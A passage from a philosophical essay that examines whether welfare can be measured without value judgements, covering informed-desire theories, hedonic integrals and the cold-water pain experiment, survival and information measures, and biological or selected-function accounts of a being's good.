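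Because V is incomputable, it is also hard to check whether its results are sensible. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison. Suppose a mouse wants to get out of the cold with probability 0.99, and each of a billion specks of matter has a probability of 0.001 of wanting the cold to continue. If every utility is on the same scale, the mouse counts for 0.99 and the specks together count for a million. The Center on Long-Term Risk guesses, in a similar case, that ten million thwarted thermostats are better than one mouse shivering for thirty seconds, but adds that how far to extend the notion of preference "is up to our hearts to decide". The blogger niplav (2023) observes that evolution behaves enough like an agent to pass many tests, yet nobody feels obliged to spend resources on copying DNA for its sake. Anyone who excludes specks and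 evolution because their preferences don't matter is making a value judgement, not just reporting what beings want.

### What a better-informed self would want

We can usually agree that people have preferences, but many of those preferences rest on mistakes. Heathwood imagines someone who badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Satisfying this desire does not seem to be in his interest.

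Heathwood thinks a theory of actual desires can handle the case. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, but the illness then frustrates his desires to feel well and to go hiking, so he is worse off overall. This reply works less clearly when someone lacks a desire for something they would love. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a person who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to. A defender of actual desires could count the desire that begins with the first bite, but would then also have to count desires created by addictive drugs.

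The usual alternative is to ask what people would want if they knew more. Peter Railton gives a detailed version in his essay *Moral Realism* (1986). For a person A, he imagines an idealised counterpart, A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in matching means to ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were about to step into A's place. The last condition matters because A may have needs that A+ lacks, such as a need for more information.

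Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. The idealised Lonnie does know, and would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, however unappealing they seem. According to Railton, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and surroundings, and the idealised Lonnie's wishes only reflect those facts. If this is right, a claim about someone's good is true or false in the same way as a claim about their digestion. The idealised self's wishes also rank the alternatives for the actual self from better to worse, and a value functional needs such a ranking for each being.

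Harsanyi combined preference autonomy with two exclusions in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He counted only a person's "true" preferences, those the person would have without factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotions that hinder rational choice. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice, even when fully informed. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another.

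Harsanyi's second exclusion is openly moral. Suppose 1,000 spectators each gain 1 unit from watching a victim lose 500. The total rises by 500 if the spectators' preferences count and falls by 500 if they don't. Harsanyi could accept that the spectators get what they want and still decide that this kind of satisfaction should not affect the total. Someone who rejects his moral reason will rank the two histories the other way.

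Some theorists hope that idealisation will remove such preferences without any moral rule, because they think nobody fully informed would want to torture kittens. Heathwood sees no reason why information must have this effect. A sadist may know exactly what the kitten feels and enjoy the act because of it. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only aim in life is to count blades of grass. Learning more about grass, or about other careers, might not change his aim either.

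### Whether the conditions of idealisation are evaluative

Railton's conditions of full information and efficient choice of means seem factual. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel summarises, David Enoch argued that people who think desires determine what is good have no good reason to impose such conditions. He compares idealisation to checking a watch's batteries. We check them because the correct time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct and a flat battery would not matter. Similarly, improving a person's desires makes sense if they are a guide to what is good independently of them, but if the desires themselves make things good, it is hard to see what there is to improve.

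Enoch allows, for the sake of argument, that idealised desires may give the right verdicts in every case. But he thinks that adopting the conditions for this reason is ad hoc, since the theorist is adjusting the procedure to produce answers that already seemed right. It would also remove the view's appeal, because the theorist's opinions about what is good would have shaped the definition. Enoch grants that theorists who admit they are revising the ordinary concept of value can defend idealisation more easily.

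Sobel replies that the conditions give the person an accurate forecast of what each option would be like, a purpose that requires no prior view of what is good. When researchers test which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, they can clean the person's palate between tastings and vary the order of the flavours. They can see that these precautions help without knowing the answer in advance, because the precautions only ensure that the person is responding to the actual flavour. A woman who is wrong about what marriage to a certain man would be like wants, in a sense, a marriage that is not available. Sobel concludes that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", and that someone who bases welfare on desires has every reason to prefer them. Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

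Sobel's reply works well for the condition that a person be informed. Facts about how pineapple tastes to someone are not facts about value, and wanting to get them right doesn't commit anyone to a theory of the good. The reply works less well for other conditions theorists often add. One common description of ideal preferences requires the person to deliberate calmly. But a furious man may accurately forecast what revenge would be like and want it for that reason. If we wait until he is calm and ask again, we have changed his temperament without improving his forecast, and we need some reason to trust the calmer temperament.

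A similar problem arises with the attitude of the idealised self. Heathwood points out that A+ might find A's ignorance and poor taste pathetic, and wish A ill. If we required A+ to care only about A's welfare, the definition would be circular, because it would define what is good for A as what someone who wants what is good for A would want A to have.

Other critics doubt that the idealised self can usefully advise the actual one. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, reports her argument that to understand a life of sympathetic attention to others, an adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. A person without empathy might care no more about that adviser's wishes than a person who hates chocolate cares what an imaginary chocolate lover would order. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes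 a related point about David, who has no feeling for music. David might love music if he knew more about it, but that does not seem to make it good for him to attend a concert tonight that he would not enjoy.

Railton can answer part of this, because A+ does not recommend what A+ would enjoy. Knowing that David would be bored, A+ might want him to stay at home, or to start with a few lessons. But this answer assumes that A+ can compare all the lives open to David, and Rosati doubts that anybody could. An adviser who fully appreciated both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate obtuseness would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own from which to prefer either. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. One of his examples was a person who has already had many kisses, and so can no longer experience another possible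 first kiss as someone who has never been kissed would.

Norlin replies that these arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything. If "full information" means all that a person is capable of knowing, the adviser can remain recognisably the same person. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed desire the most plausible basis for welfare. But a lower standard can be set in many ways. Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and David Lewis required accurate imagination. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that different procedures may lead to very different results, and recommends choosing a plausible one anyway. These standards could give opposite answers about whether sailing is good for someone who would love it after a month at sea but would hate the thought of it after reading every book on the subject.

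### Desires that adapt

Preferences can be satisfied in two ways, by changing the world or by changing the preferences. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, argues that the second way is sometimes right. If a teenager with a terrible voice longs to be a pop star, her parents do well to interest her in painting. But Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, people in the machine passionately want it to have died on a Tuesday. Their total satisfaction could not be higher, yet few of us would think that everyone ought to use the machine.

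The drug in the history Sedated, which replaces people's ambitions with bliss, is a milder version of the machine. Under the drug, each being scores 9 by its present desires and 2 by its earlier ones, compared with 6 in the status quo. An obvious objection is that people don't want anyone to tamper with their wants, but this objection works only if we count the wants they had before the drug. Zinke notes that the machine could first change the highest-order preferences, including the wish to be left alone, after which nobody would object.

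Idealisation does not decide the case either. A fully informed version of the person before the drug would still have their ambitions and would see how the drug would end them. A fully informed version of the same person after the drug would know about those ambitions but feel no pull towards them. The two may well disagree about the drug.

Oesterheld's sum runs over every time step, so it includes both sets of desires, weighted by how long each lasts. Suppose the scores stay at 9 and 2 no matter when the drug arrives. If it arrives after one tenth of each life, the average score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, an improvement on the status quo. If it arrives after nine tenths, the average is 2.7, less than half the status quo. It seems odd that a government could change Sedated from a large loss to an improvement by drugging people at a younger age.

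Desire theorists have proposed other rules for choosing among desires, and Heathwood reviews several. R. M. Hare counted only what people want at a given time for that same time. This gives a sensible answer when a man who has planned for years to skydive on his fortieth birthday wakes up that morning dreading it. In Sedated, the rule gives each being up to the moment of the drug its ordinary score and each being afterwards a 9, so it counts the drug as a gain. Derek Parfit's case of a harmless addiction counts against this kind of rule. Someone is offered a drug that creates a very strong desire for another dose every morning, along with a lifetime's supply. The daily satisfactions add up, but Parfit believes few people would accept the offer.

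Parfit concludes that we should consult people's preferences about their lives as a whole. Most people would reject a life of addiction, and probably a life of sedation too, if we asked them before it began. But some people, and presumably most animals, have no preferences about whole lives, and the sedated beings might now prefer theirs. Zinke considers the simpler rule of satisfying the preferences that beings already have and changing them only if they cannot be satisfied. This would rule out both the drug and the machine. Zinke argues, however, that nothing in the idea of maximising satisfied preferences supports this rule. It seems to rest on the view that people should shape their own preferences, which is a value the theorist has brought in, whether or not the beings themselves still hold it.

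### Desires about distant events

In the standard theory, a desire is satisfied when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person finds out. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and years later the stranger is cured. It is implausible that Parfit's life went better at that moment. Yet Oesterheld's utility functions apply to complete histories, so this event, and even events after Parfit's death, would count towards Parfit's welfare.

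Counting such desires also favours popular people. Suppose two patients equally want the only dose of a medicine. One has ten friends who want that patient to recover as much as they want anything for themselves, and the other has nobody. Curing the first patient satisfies eleven strong desires, compared with one for the second. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this double counting and finds it strange, but doubts that the effect is large in practice, since most people care mainly about themselves.

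Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for states of affairs that cannot obtain at a time unless the person exists at that time. This rules out the stranger's cure and everything that happens after death. Heathwood objects that it also rules out parents' desires for their children to do well and a fan's desire for a team to win, which some people hold as intensely as any desire about themselves. He has proposed instead that a satisfied desire benefits us only if we are aware that it is satisfied. A fan who hears that the team won benefits, and so would Parfit if he learned of the cure. This rule implies that a wife is not harmed by her husband's affair if she never finds out and it changes nothing else in her life. Some philosophers find that unacceptable, and a few accept that the stranger's recovery does benefit Parfit.

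These rules can settle whether extinction is a loss. In the earlier example of voluntary, childless extinction, everyone alive at the end gets what they want. But many people in earlier generations presumably hoped that humanity would continue long after their deaths. If the desires of the dead count, the childless generation frustrates billions of strong preferences, and its peaceful end may be a catastrophe. Under Overvold's rule or Heathwood's, those hopes have no bearing on anyone's welfare. If the earlier generations had left a record, we could learn from it how much they wanted humanity to go on, but not whether failing them made their lives go worse.

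## The view that pleasure and pain can be measured as natural quantities

Desire theories struggle with events that never enter a person's experience, such as the cure of Parfit's stranger. Hedonism avoids this problem because it makes a being's welfare depend only on how its experiences feel. It also seems to offer a neutral value functional. A headache is a real state that begins and ends at particular times and varies in how much it hurts. If welfare is pleasure minus pain, we can measure how well a life went much as we measure a year's rainfall, by adding up the rate at each moment.

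### From Bentham to the integral

Jeremy Bentham proposed adding up pleasures and pains in 1789. According to Read's essay on Bentham and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Bentham listed 14 simple kinds of pleasure and 13 of pain, ranging from the senses to piety, and thought they could all be compared in amount. The unit was a just noticeable change in happiness lasting a minimal moment. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined "a psychophysical machine, continually registering the height of pleasure" that a person feels. The machine would draw a curve over time, and the area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's quantity of happiness.

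Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, worked out what we have to assume for this area to be the right measure. They start from instant utility, the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment, which is positive for pleasure, negative for pain and zero for neither. If u(t) is a being's instant utility at time t, its total utility over a period of length T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

If instant utility stays constant between occasional changes, the integral is the sum of each level multiplied by its duration. Ten minutes at +3 followed by five minutes at −4 gives 30 − 20 = 10. For a hedonist, U over a whole life is the being's welfare, and an aggregation rule can combine the welfares of many beings.

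Economists usually infer utility from choices instead. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between the toasters, even though one of them hurts. They also argue, against a common view, that private feelings can be measured. In a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings of the examination.

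### Facts and judgements behind the integral

The theory requires measurements that can tell us which of two moments is more pleasant and whether a moment is neutral. Both judgements are claims about experience that evidence could support or refute. Kahneman and colleagues compare the neutral point with temperature. If you keep one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, so the same neutral feeling can have different causes. They concede that the scale is unlikely to stay constant across very different situations, such as a person's infancy and adulthood.

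The axioms are harder to read as facts. One is that adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility. An instrument could show that an hour was neutral, but not that a neutral hour adds nothing to a person's welfare. *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999) instead defines happiness over a period as average utility. An hour at 6 followed by a neutral hour has the same total as the first hour alone, but half the average. Both figures are correct, so choosing one as the measure of welfare requires a reason beyond the measurements.

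Another axiom says that more instant utility at any moment never lowers the total. Someone who thinks a torturer's life goes worse because he enjoys his work will reject this axiom, even if they agree about how much he enjoys it.

The crucial axiom requires that if one episode is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it. The order of moments is therefore irrelevant, and only the time spent at each level of pleasure or pain matters. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, objects with the example of John, who rates his enjoyment of a football game at 6 and of a beer afterwards at 7, for a total of 13. If he has the beer first, he rates it at 5 and the game, on a full stomach, at −3, for a total of 2. But the axiom concerns the order of feelings, not of events, and the totals differ because John's feelings differ in the two cases.

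A better test compares two lives with exactly the same feelings in opposite orders. One rises from 2 to 8 and the other falls from 8 to 2, where each number already includes any hope, dread or regret. Philosophers who value improvement for its own sake prefer the rising life. Mitrouchev reports that Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care about the order. More measurement would not settle the disagreement, because the two lives contain the same readings.

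In this theory, a pain also counts the same whenever it occurs. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a much milder pain on a Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Most people would probably agree, but they would be judging what the man has reason to care about, not how much the pain will hurt.

With these three axioms and a technical condition of continuity, Kahneman and colleagues prove that total utility ranks episodes by

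∫₀ᵀ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never falls as instant utility rises, and v(0) = 0. The axioms leave v open, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Compare 10 minutes of pain at 8 with 25 minutes at 4. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the sums are 80 and 100, and the longer episode is worse. If v squares each pain rating, they are 640 and 400, and the shorter episode is worse.

Kahneman and colleagues get the plain integral by adding an axiom, which implies that easing pain by one point for a minute counts the same at every level. We could try to make this true by giving the scale equal steps. Bentham's just noticeable steps are equal in one factual sense, since a person can barely detect each of them. But people who give priority to relieving agony will say that the step from 7 to 8 matters more than the one from 1 to 2, even if they are equally noticeable.

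Mitrouchev describes the irrelevance of order and of dates as normative rules, but the four axioms of the 1997 theory as technical assumptions. Calling the axioms technical seems too generous, since a person could accept every reading of Edgeworth's machine and still reject any of them.

### The cold-water experiment

Two of the axioms together imply that adding a painful stretch to an episode can never make it better. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people choose accordingly. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each went through two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. The experimenters varied the order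 of the trials and which hand was used in each. The students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and chose which of the first two to repeat.

Twenty-two of the 32 students (69 per cent) chose the long trial, as did 24 of 37 in a replication without the dial. Suppose, rounding the average readings, that pain stays at 8 for the first 60 seconds of each trial and at 6 for the extra 30 seconds of the long one. Total pain is then 60 × 8 = 480 in the short trial and 480 + 30 × 6 = 660 in the long one, so most students chose the trial with more total pain.

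Kahneman and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people remember pain roughly as the average of its worst and last moments, which is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long. Consistent with this, 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but made little use of this when they chose.

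The experiment therefore shows that choices and memories can be poor guides to how much pain a person has felt. Whether the choice was a mistake depends on what the students had reason to want. Kahneman and colleagues argue that it was, because nobody mentioned an advantage that justified the extra pain. They also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. In related experiments, people who compared descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side almost always preferred the short one.

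This is good evidence that the students would have rejected their own choice on reflection, but it does little to support the integral in particular, because any rule that counts extra pain as a loss also ranks the long trial as worse. Squaring the ratings, for example, gives 4,920 for the long trial and 3,840 for the short one. The average also ranks the long trial as worse if both trials are measured over the same 90 seconds. The long trial then averages about 7.3 (660 / 90), and the short trial about 5.3 if the student spends the last 30 seconds drying a hand without pain. The long trial has the lower average only if those 30 seconds are left out of the short trial, which then averages 8.

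Whether added pain lowers total utility also depends on how long we measure. In a later experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the examination more favourably, and the researchers hoped that better memories would make patients more willing to return. The extra minute lowers total utility over the examination, but it could raise total utility over a lifetime if a patient comes back and the doctor finds a disease early. Read doubts that any episode is independent of the rest of a life. If none is, utility has to be integrated over the whole life.

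Kahneman eventually lost faith in the project. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people want to be satisfied with their lives as they remember them, rather than happy in his sense, moment by moment. A hedonist can reply that welfare doesn't depend on what people want, but can then no longer cite the students' considered preference for less pain as support for the integral.

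### What pleasure is

The integral requires a single quality for u(t) to measure. According to phenomenological theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, while attitudinal theories define it as a pleasure because the being who has it likes it, wants it or otherwise favours it.

The main argument for attitudinal theories is that pleasures feel very different from one another. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a powerful thirst, hearing music, solving a hard puzzle and learning that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they all shared. Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, replies that seeing a lemon and seeing a sunny sky are also very different experiences, yet both are bright. Pleasures may similarly share the quality of feeling good, usually mixed with many other qualities. If so, Edgeworth's machine could measure pleasure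 much as a light meter measures brightness.

If an attitudinal theory is right, the machine has to measure how much a being likes its experience, and some of the difficulties of desire theories return. A smoker may enjoy a cigarette and wish he didn't enjoy it. Someone has to decide whether this wish reduces his pleasure or is a separate attitude that doesn't count. If a being cannot report its likes, we have to infer them from its body and behaviour, and Oesterheld's preference theory needed a prior for the same inference. Attitudinal hedonism still has one advantage over desire theories, because the attitude concerns a present experience, so a stranger's recovery makes no difference to the welfare of someone else who never learns of it.

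Bramble (2019), in *Unknown pleasures*, argues that attitudinal theories cannot account for pleasures and pains that a person is entirely unaware of at the time. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, ask whether the relevant attitude always comes with a certain feeling. If it doesn't, an experience that feels exactly like your agony could be a pleasure for someone who favoured it. If it does, pleasures have a feeling in common after all, and the main argument against phenomenological theories fails. This dilemma helps the hedonist who wants a natural quantity, but Bramble's unnoticed pleasures would be hard to detect with any instrument that relied on people's reports.

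### Happiness as a belief

Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models*, gives an exact version of a related view, on which happiness consists in believing that one's preferences are fulfilled. He takes the welfare formula from his preference theory and replaces u(h), the actual utility of the history, with an expected value:

H(s) = Σᵤ P(u | s) · E[u(h) | s].

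The last term is the expected value of u over possible histories, given that s exists. Oesterheld proposes that a brain's physical state carries information about the world, and that a rational being would believe what this information supports.

His example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read about it, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain contains traces of all this. Suppose her goal assigns a value of 10 to a healthy environment and 0 to a ruined one, and the probability that the environment is healthy, given these traces, is only 20 per cent. Anna's happiness is then 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the environment is in fact healthy, her welfare would be 10 under the preference theory.

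Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula probably does not fully capture happiness. It uses everything that an ideal reasoner could infer from a brain, even if the brain's owner has not inferred it. For example, Bob might know statistics that imply a 0.01 per cent chance that he will die in a car crash next year, but think he drives better than most people and believe the chance is 0.0001 per cent. He would then be happier than the formula implies. The formula also gives old beliefs the same weight as new ones, although winning the lottery seems to delight people much more in the first week than years later.

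The formula defines happiness in terms of preferences, so it needs the prior over utility functions that Oesterheld called subjective. It also needs a probability for each possible history. A toothache lowers H(s) only if the sufferer prefers not to have it, and then only as one unfulfilled preference among others. A hedonist who thinks pain is bad because of how it feels will not accept this as a measure of pain.

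### Whether feeling good shows that pleasure is good

If someone built Edgeworth's machine and everyone accepted its readings, we would have a neutral measure of pleasure, but treating it as a measure of welfare would require the further claim that welfare is pleasure. In their 1997 theory, Kahneman and colleagues keep measurement separate from this kind of claim by restricting their analysis to cases where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". Read gives the example of Vincent van Gogh, who might have preferred his life of struggle to an unremarkable but happier one. The machine could show which life had more pleasure, but not which was better for him.

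Some hedonists think we need no separate value judgement because pleasure's goodness is evident in the feeling. Sinhababu argues that people have disagreed so widely about morality, on subjects from slavery to revenge, that most ways of forming moral beliefs must be unreliable. We should therefore keep only the moral beliefs that come from a reliable process. Sinhababu counts introspection as reliable, since creatures that could not tell what they were experiencing would have struggled to survive. On this view, when we attend to pleasure, we notice that it is good, just as we notice that our experience of lemon yellow is bright.

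In *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, Hewitt (2008), who later published as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, holds that intrinsic goodness is a felt quality that all positive experiences share, and that we get our concept of goodness from feeling it. If this is right, a machine that measures pleasure also measures value, and the hedonist adds no evaluative assumption to the facts.

The main reply is that "feels good" describes an experience, whereas "is good" evaluates it. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith imagines a nihilist who believes that nothing is good or bad. The nihilist can agree that pleasure exists, that it feels good, and that nobody could be wrong about how it feels, and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote it. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, being directly aware of a feeling does not make us aware of goodness. If goodness is a natural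 property, we still need to know why "good" refers to pleasure rather than to something else, and we cannot learn this by attending to pleasure.

Hewitt can answer the last question because she defines goodness as the felt quality. But Carlsmith points out that her answer then rests entirely on the definition, which also makes it incoherent to say that some pleasure is not good in any respect. G. E. Moore's open question argument challenges claims of this kind. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu instead defines the good as what should please everyone. He holds that a pleasant feeling such as hope is accurate when its object is pleasant too, as a picture is accurate when it looks like its subject, so pleasure is what everyone should hope for. But someone who is delighted by a friend's courage, and thinks courage good in itself, has no reason to accept that delight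 can be accurate only about pleasure.

Even if introspection shows that pleasure is good, it does not show that nothing else is. Carlsmith describes Phoebe, a physicist who firmly refused to enter a machine that would give her a more pleasant life among simulated people. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in it anyway. Her total pleasure rises, but many people will think he has wronged her, and some will think her life now goes worse. Sinhababu's argument gives us grounds to doubt these judgements, since they don't come from introspection, but he claims only that we should doubt such values, not deny them.

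Introspection also reveals only one moment at a time, so it cannot show how to add the moments up. Nobody can feel, in a single moment, whether 25 minutes of pain rated 4 is worse than 10 minutes rated 8. Hewitt accepts that the total needs its own defence, and argues that pursuing anything but the greatest balance of good over bad experience would arbitrarily ignore some experiences. But a rule that squares the ratings of pain still counts every experience, while giving more weight to the worst ones.

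## The view that survival, biological function or open options set the standard

Desire theories and hedonism define a being's welfare by its wants or feelings, so they are hard to apply when those are difficult to detect. Other theories base their standard on what kind of thing the being is. They may treat it as a system that keeps itself in existence, as a product of its species or of natural selection, or as an agent whose actions affect its surroundings. With such a standard, we could judge how a bacterium or an alien is faring without knowing whether it wants or feels anything.

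### Survival

Information theory measures how strongly two things are correlated, whatever the correlation means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose that the correlations that are meaningful for a physical system are the ones it needs to keep existing. This is a theory of meaning rather than welfare, but it includes an exact measure of survival.

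Kolchinsky and Wolpert divide the world into a system and its environment, and choose a probability distribution over their starting states and a later time τ. A viability function then measures the system's "degree of existence" at τ. They use negative entropy:

V = Σₓ p(x) · log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. A system that is certain to be in one particular state scores 0, the maximum, and one that is equally likely to be in any of eight states scores −3. The reason for this choice is that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium. If the probability is spread over many arrangements, the bacterium is unlikely to be alive.

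To find out what information is worth to the system, they compare its actual future with one in which they have scrambled its correlations with the environment. If x and y are the starting states of the system and the environment, scrambling replaces the joint probability p(x, y) with p(x) · p(y). The value of the information is the resulting loss of viability:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

If we swap rocks between fields, they last just as long, so information has almost no value for a rock. Moving a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean also hardly affects it over an hour. But a bird that has hidden food and remembers where is more likely to starve if we move it to a different forest. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

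In their simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle and knows where the food is. This is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it does not need to distinguish the three middle places, and only about 1.37 bits matter for its survival. Scrambling all the information lowers the agent's viability by about 22.1 bits after five time steps.

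None of this mentions wants or feelings, but the scientist has several choices to make. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the viability function comes from the scientist, not the system. The scientist also chooses the starting distribution, the time scale (for humans, they suggest somewhere between 100 milliseconds and 100 years) and the boundary of the system. If someone depends on an artificial pancreas, a fault in the device is either damage to the system or a change in its environment, depending on where the scientist draws the boundary. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that the scientist could choose more objectively by looking for the boundary, time scale and starting distribution that give the most meaningful information, but that rule also needs a justification.

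If we measured welfare by negative entropy, a corpse in liquid nitrogen would score higher than a living person, because cooling a body lowers its entropy. We can correct this without an evaluative assumption by using another viability function that Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss, the probability that the system is in a state in which it can keep maintaining itself. They warn that these states are very hard to specify, even for a bacterium, but the difficulty is scientific rather than evaluative.

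The value of information also gives the frozen corpse a low score, but it is a poor measure of welfare because it is high when survival depends on knowledge. A bird surrounded by food would lose nothing if its information were scrambled, so it would score no higher than a rock, and lower than a bird that has to remember every place it hid food to survive the winter.

A harder case is a prisoner whose captors torture him for decades while doctors keep him in good health. His survival is secure, so he scores well. Like a count of deaths, a standard based on survival misses the harm in the history Oppressed. A defender can reply that severe pain usually threatens survival, but the doctors have removed that threat. Insisting that the prisoner is doing well keeps the definition neutral, but gives us little reason to think that it defines welfare. Saying that only a life worth living counts adds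 an evaluative assumption. Kolchinsky and Wolpert observe that continued existence is almost always necessary for achieving any other goal. That is a reason to include survival in a value functional, but not to exclude everything else.

### Natural goodness

Philippa Foot offered a richer biological standard in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on work by Michael Thompson. Thompson studied sentences like those in field guides, such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence is true even though most mayflies die before they can breed, so unlike the norms in the statistical theory of health, it does not describe the average member of the species. Together, such sentences describe how a species lives.

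Foot argued that some of them also describe what a good member of the species is like. If wolves live by hunting in packs, a wolf that shares the food but does not join the hunt is defective, just as a tree with weak roots is. She thought judgements about human beings have the same structure. People need to be able to rely on one another's promises, so someone who breaks promises without a thought has a defect too.

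Foot held that evaluating a living thing is a way of stating facts about it, and she did not claim to avoid evaluation. Her view is most plausible for plants and animals, where the relevant facts concern survival and reproduction. But she denied that the human good consists only of these. She thought that the inability to have children is a defect in a human being, but that a decision not to have them need not be. Drawing that distinction requires a view about what makes a human life good, which a description of how humans live does not supply.

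Even for animals, being a good member of a species can differ from faring well. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal to defend the hive. A bee that held back would be defective as a worker bee, but the sting was hardly good for the bee that died. A defender of the view could reply that the bee's good lies in the life of the hive, but that is a claim about whose good counts, and biology alone does not establish it.

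### Functions that come from natural selection

Many philosophers of biology explain function by history instead. On this etiological account, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is why we have hearts. A being's good is then whatever promotes the ends for which selection shaped it. Claims about past selection are factual, so this appears to provide a standard without an evaluative assumption.

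Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not use selection in their theory because it applies only to things with an evolutionary past, and they want a definition that depends on how a system works now. This limit also matters for welfare. If chance produced an exact copy of a frog, the copy would catch flies and escape from herons as well as the original. But its organs would have no selected functions, so if welfare depended on such functions, nothing could be good or bad for it.

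An animal can also fulfil its selected functions while its life goes badly. During mating, the male redback spider somersaults onto the female's jaws, and she often eats him. The biologist Maydianne Andrade found that males who were eaten fertilised more eggs. If selection favoured the somersault for this reason, his death is a success by the standard of selected function. A defender might count only functions that benefit the individual, but would then need a separate account of benefit.

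### Whether a corkscrew has a good of its own

The philosophers John Basl and Ronald Sandler accept the etiological account and argue that it covers far more than living things. They direct this argument at biocentrists, who think that every living thing has a good of its own that gives it a moral claim on us. A plant presumably has no wants or feelings, so its good has to come from its ends, and selection explains why it has them. But people also select designs for what they do, so a thermostat has the end of keeping a room at a certain temperature. If selected ends are enough to give a plant a good, a thermostat has one too.

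Basl developed the argument in *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the book, he concludes that corkscrews and computers have a welfare. If everything with a welfare has moral status, as biocentrists claim, then corkscrews have moral status too, a conclusion Basl thinks nobody will accept.

One reply is that a corkscrew's ends are derivative, since it is for opening bottles only because people want wine. But engineers may one day build organisms for a purpose, and those organisms' ends would be derivative in the same way. It would be strange if a designed bacterium had no good of its own while a natural bacterium with the same structure had one.

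Another reply is to give up the etiological account. In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) criticises Basl and Sandler for relying on selection and examines an organisational account instead, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system that maintains it. The heart and the rest of the body keep each other alive, but pulling corks does not maintain a corkscrew. *Organism and Artifact?* argues that the organisational account also deals better with designed organisms, which have no history of natural selection. Basl defends the etiological account in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*.

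The organisational account excludes corkscrews, but some philosophers accept that it includes flames and hurricanes, which also keep themselves going. A biocentrist could add that only living things count, but without a further reason this just restates the belief that biocentrists set out to justify.

One can also consistently accept that corkscrews have a welfare and deny that it matters morally. The claim that they have a welfare may even be evaluatively neutral. But anyone who builds a value functional then has to decide whether to include that welfare, which requires the same kind of value judgement as excluding Oesterheld's specks of matter.

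### Deriving values from evolution

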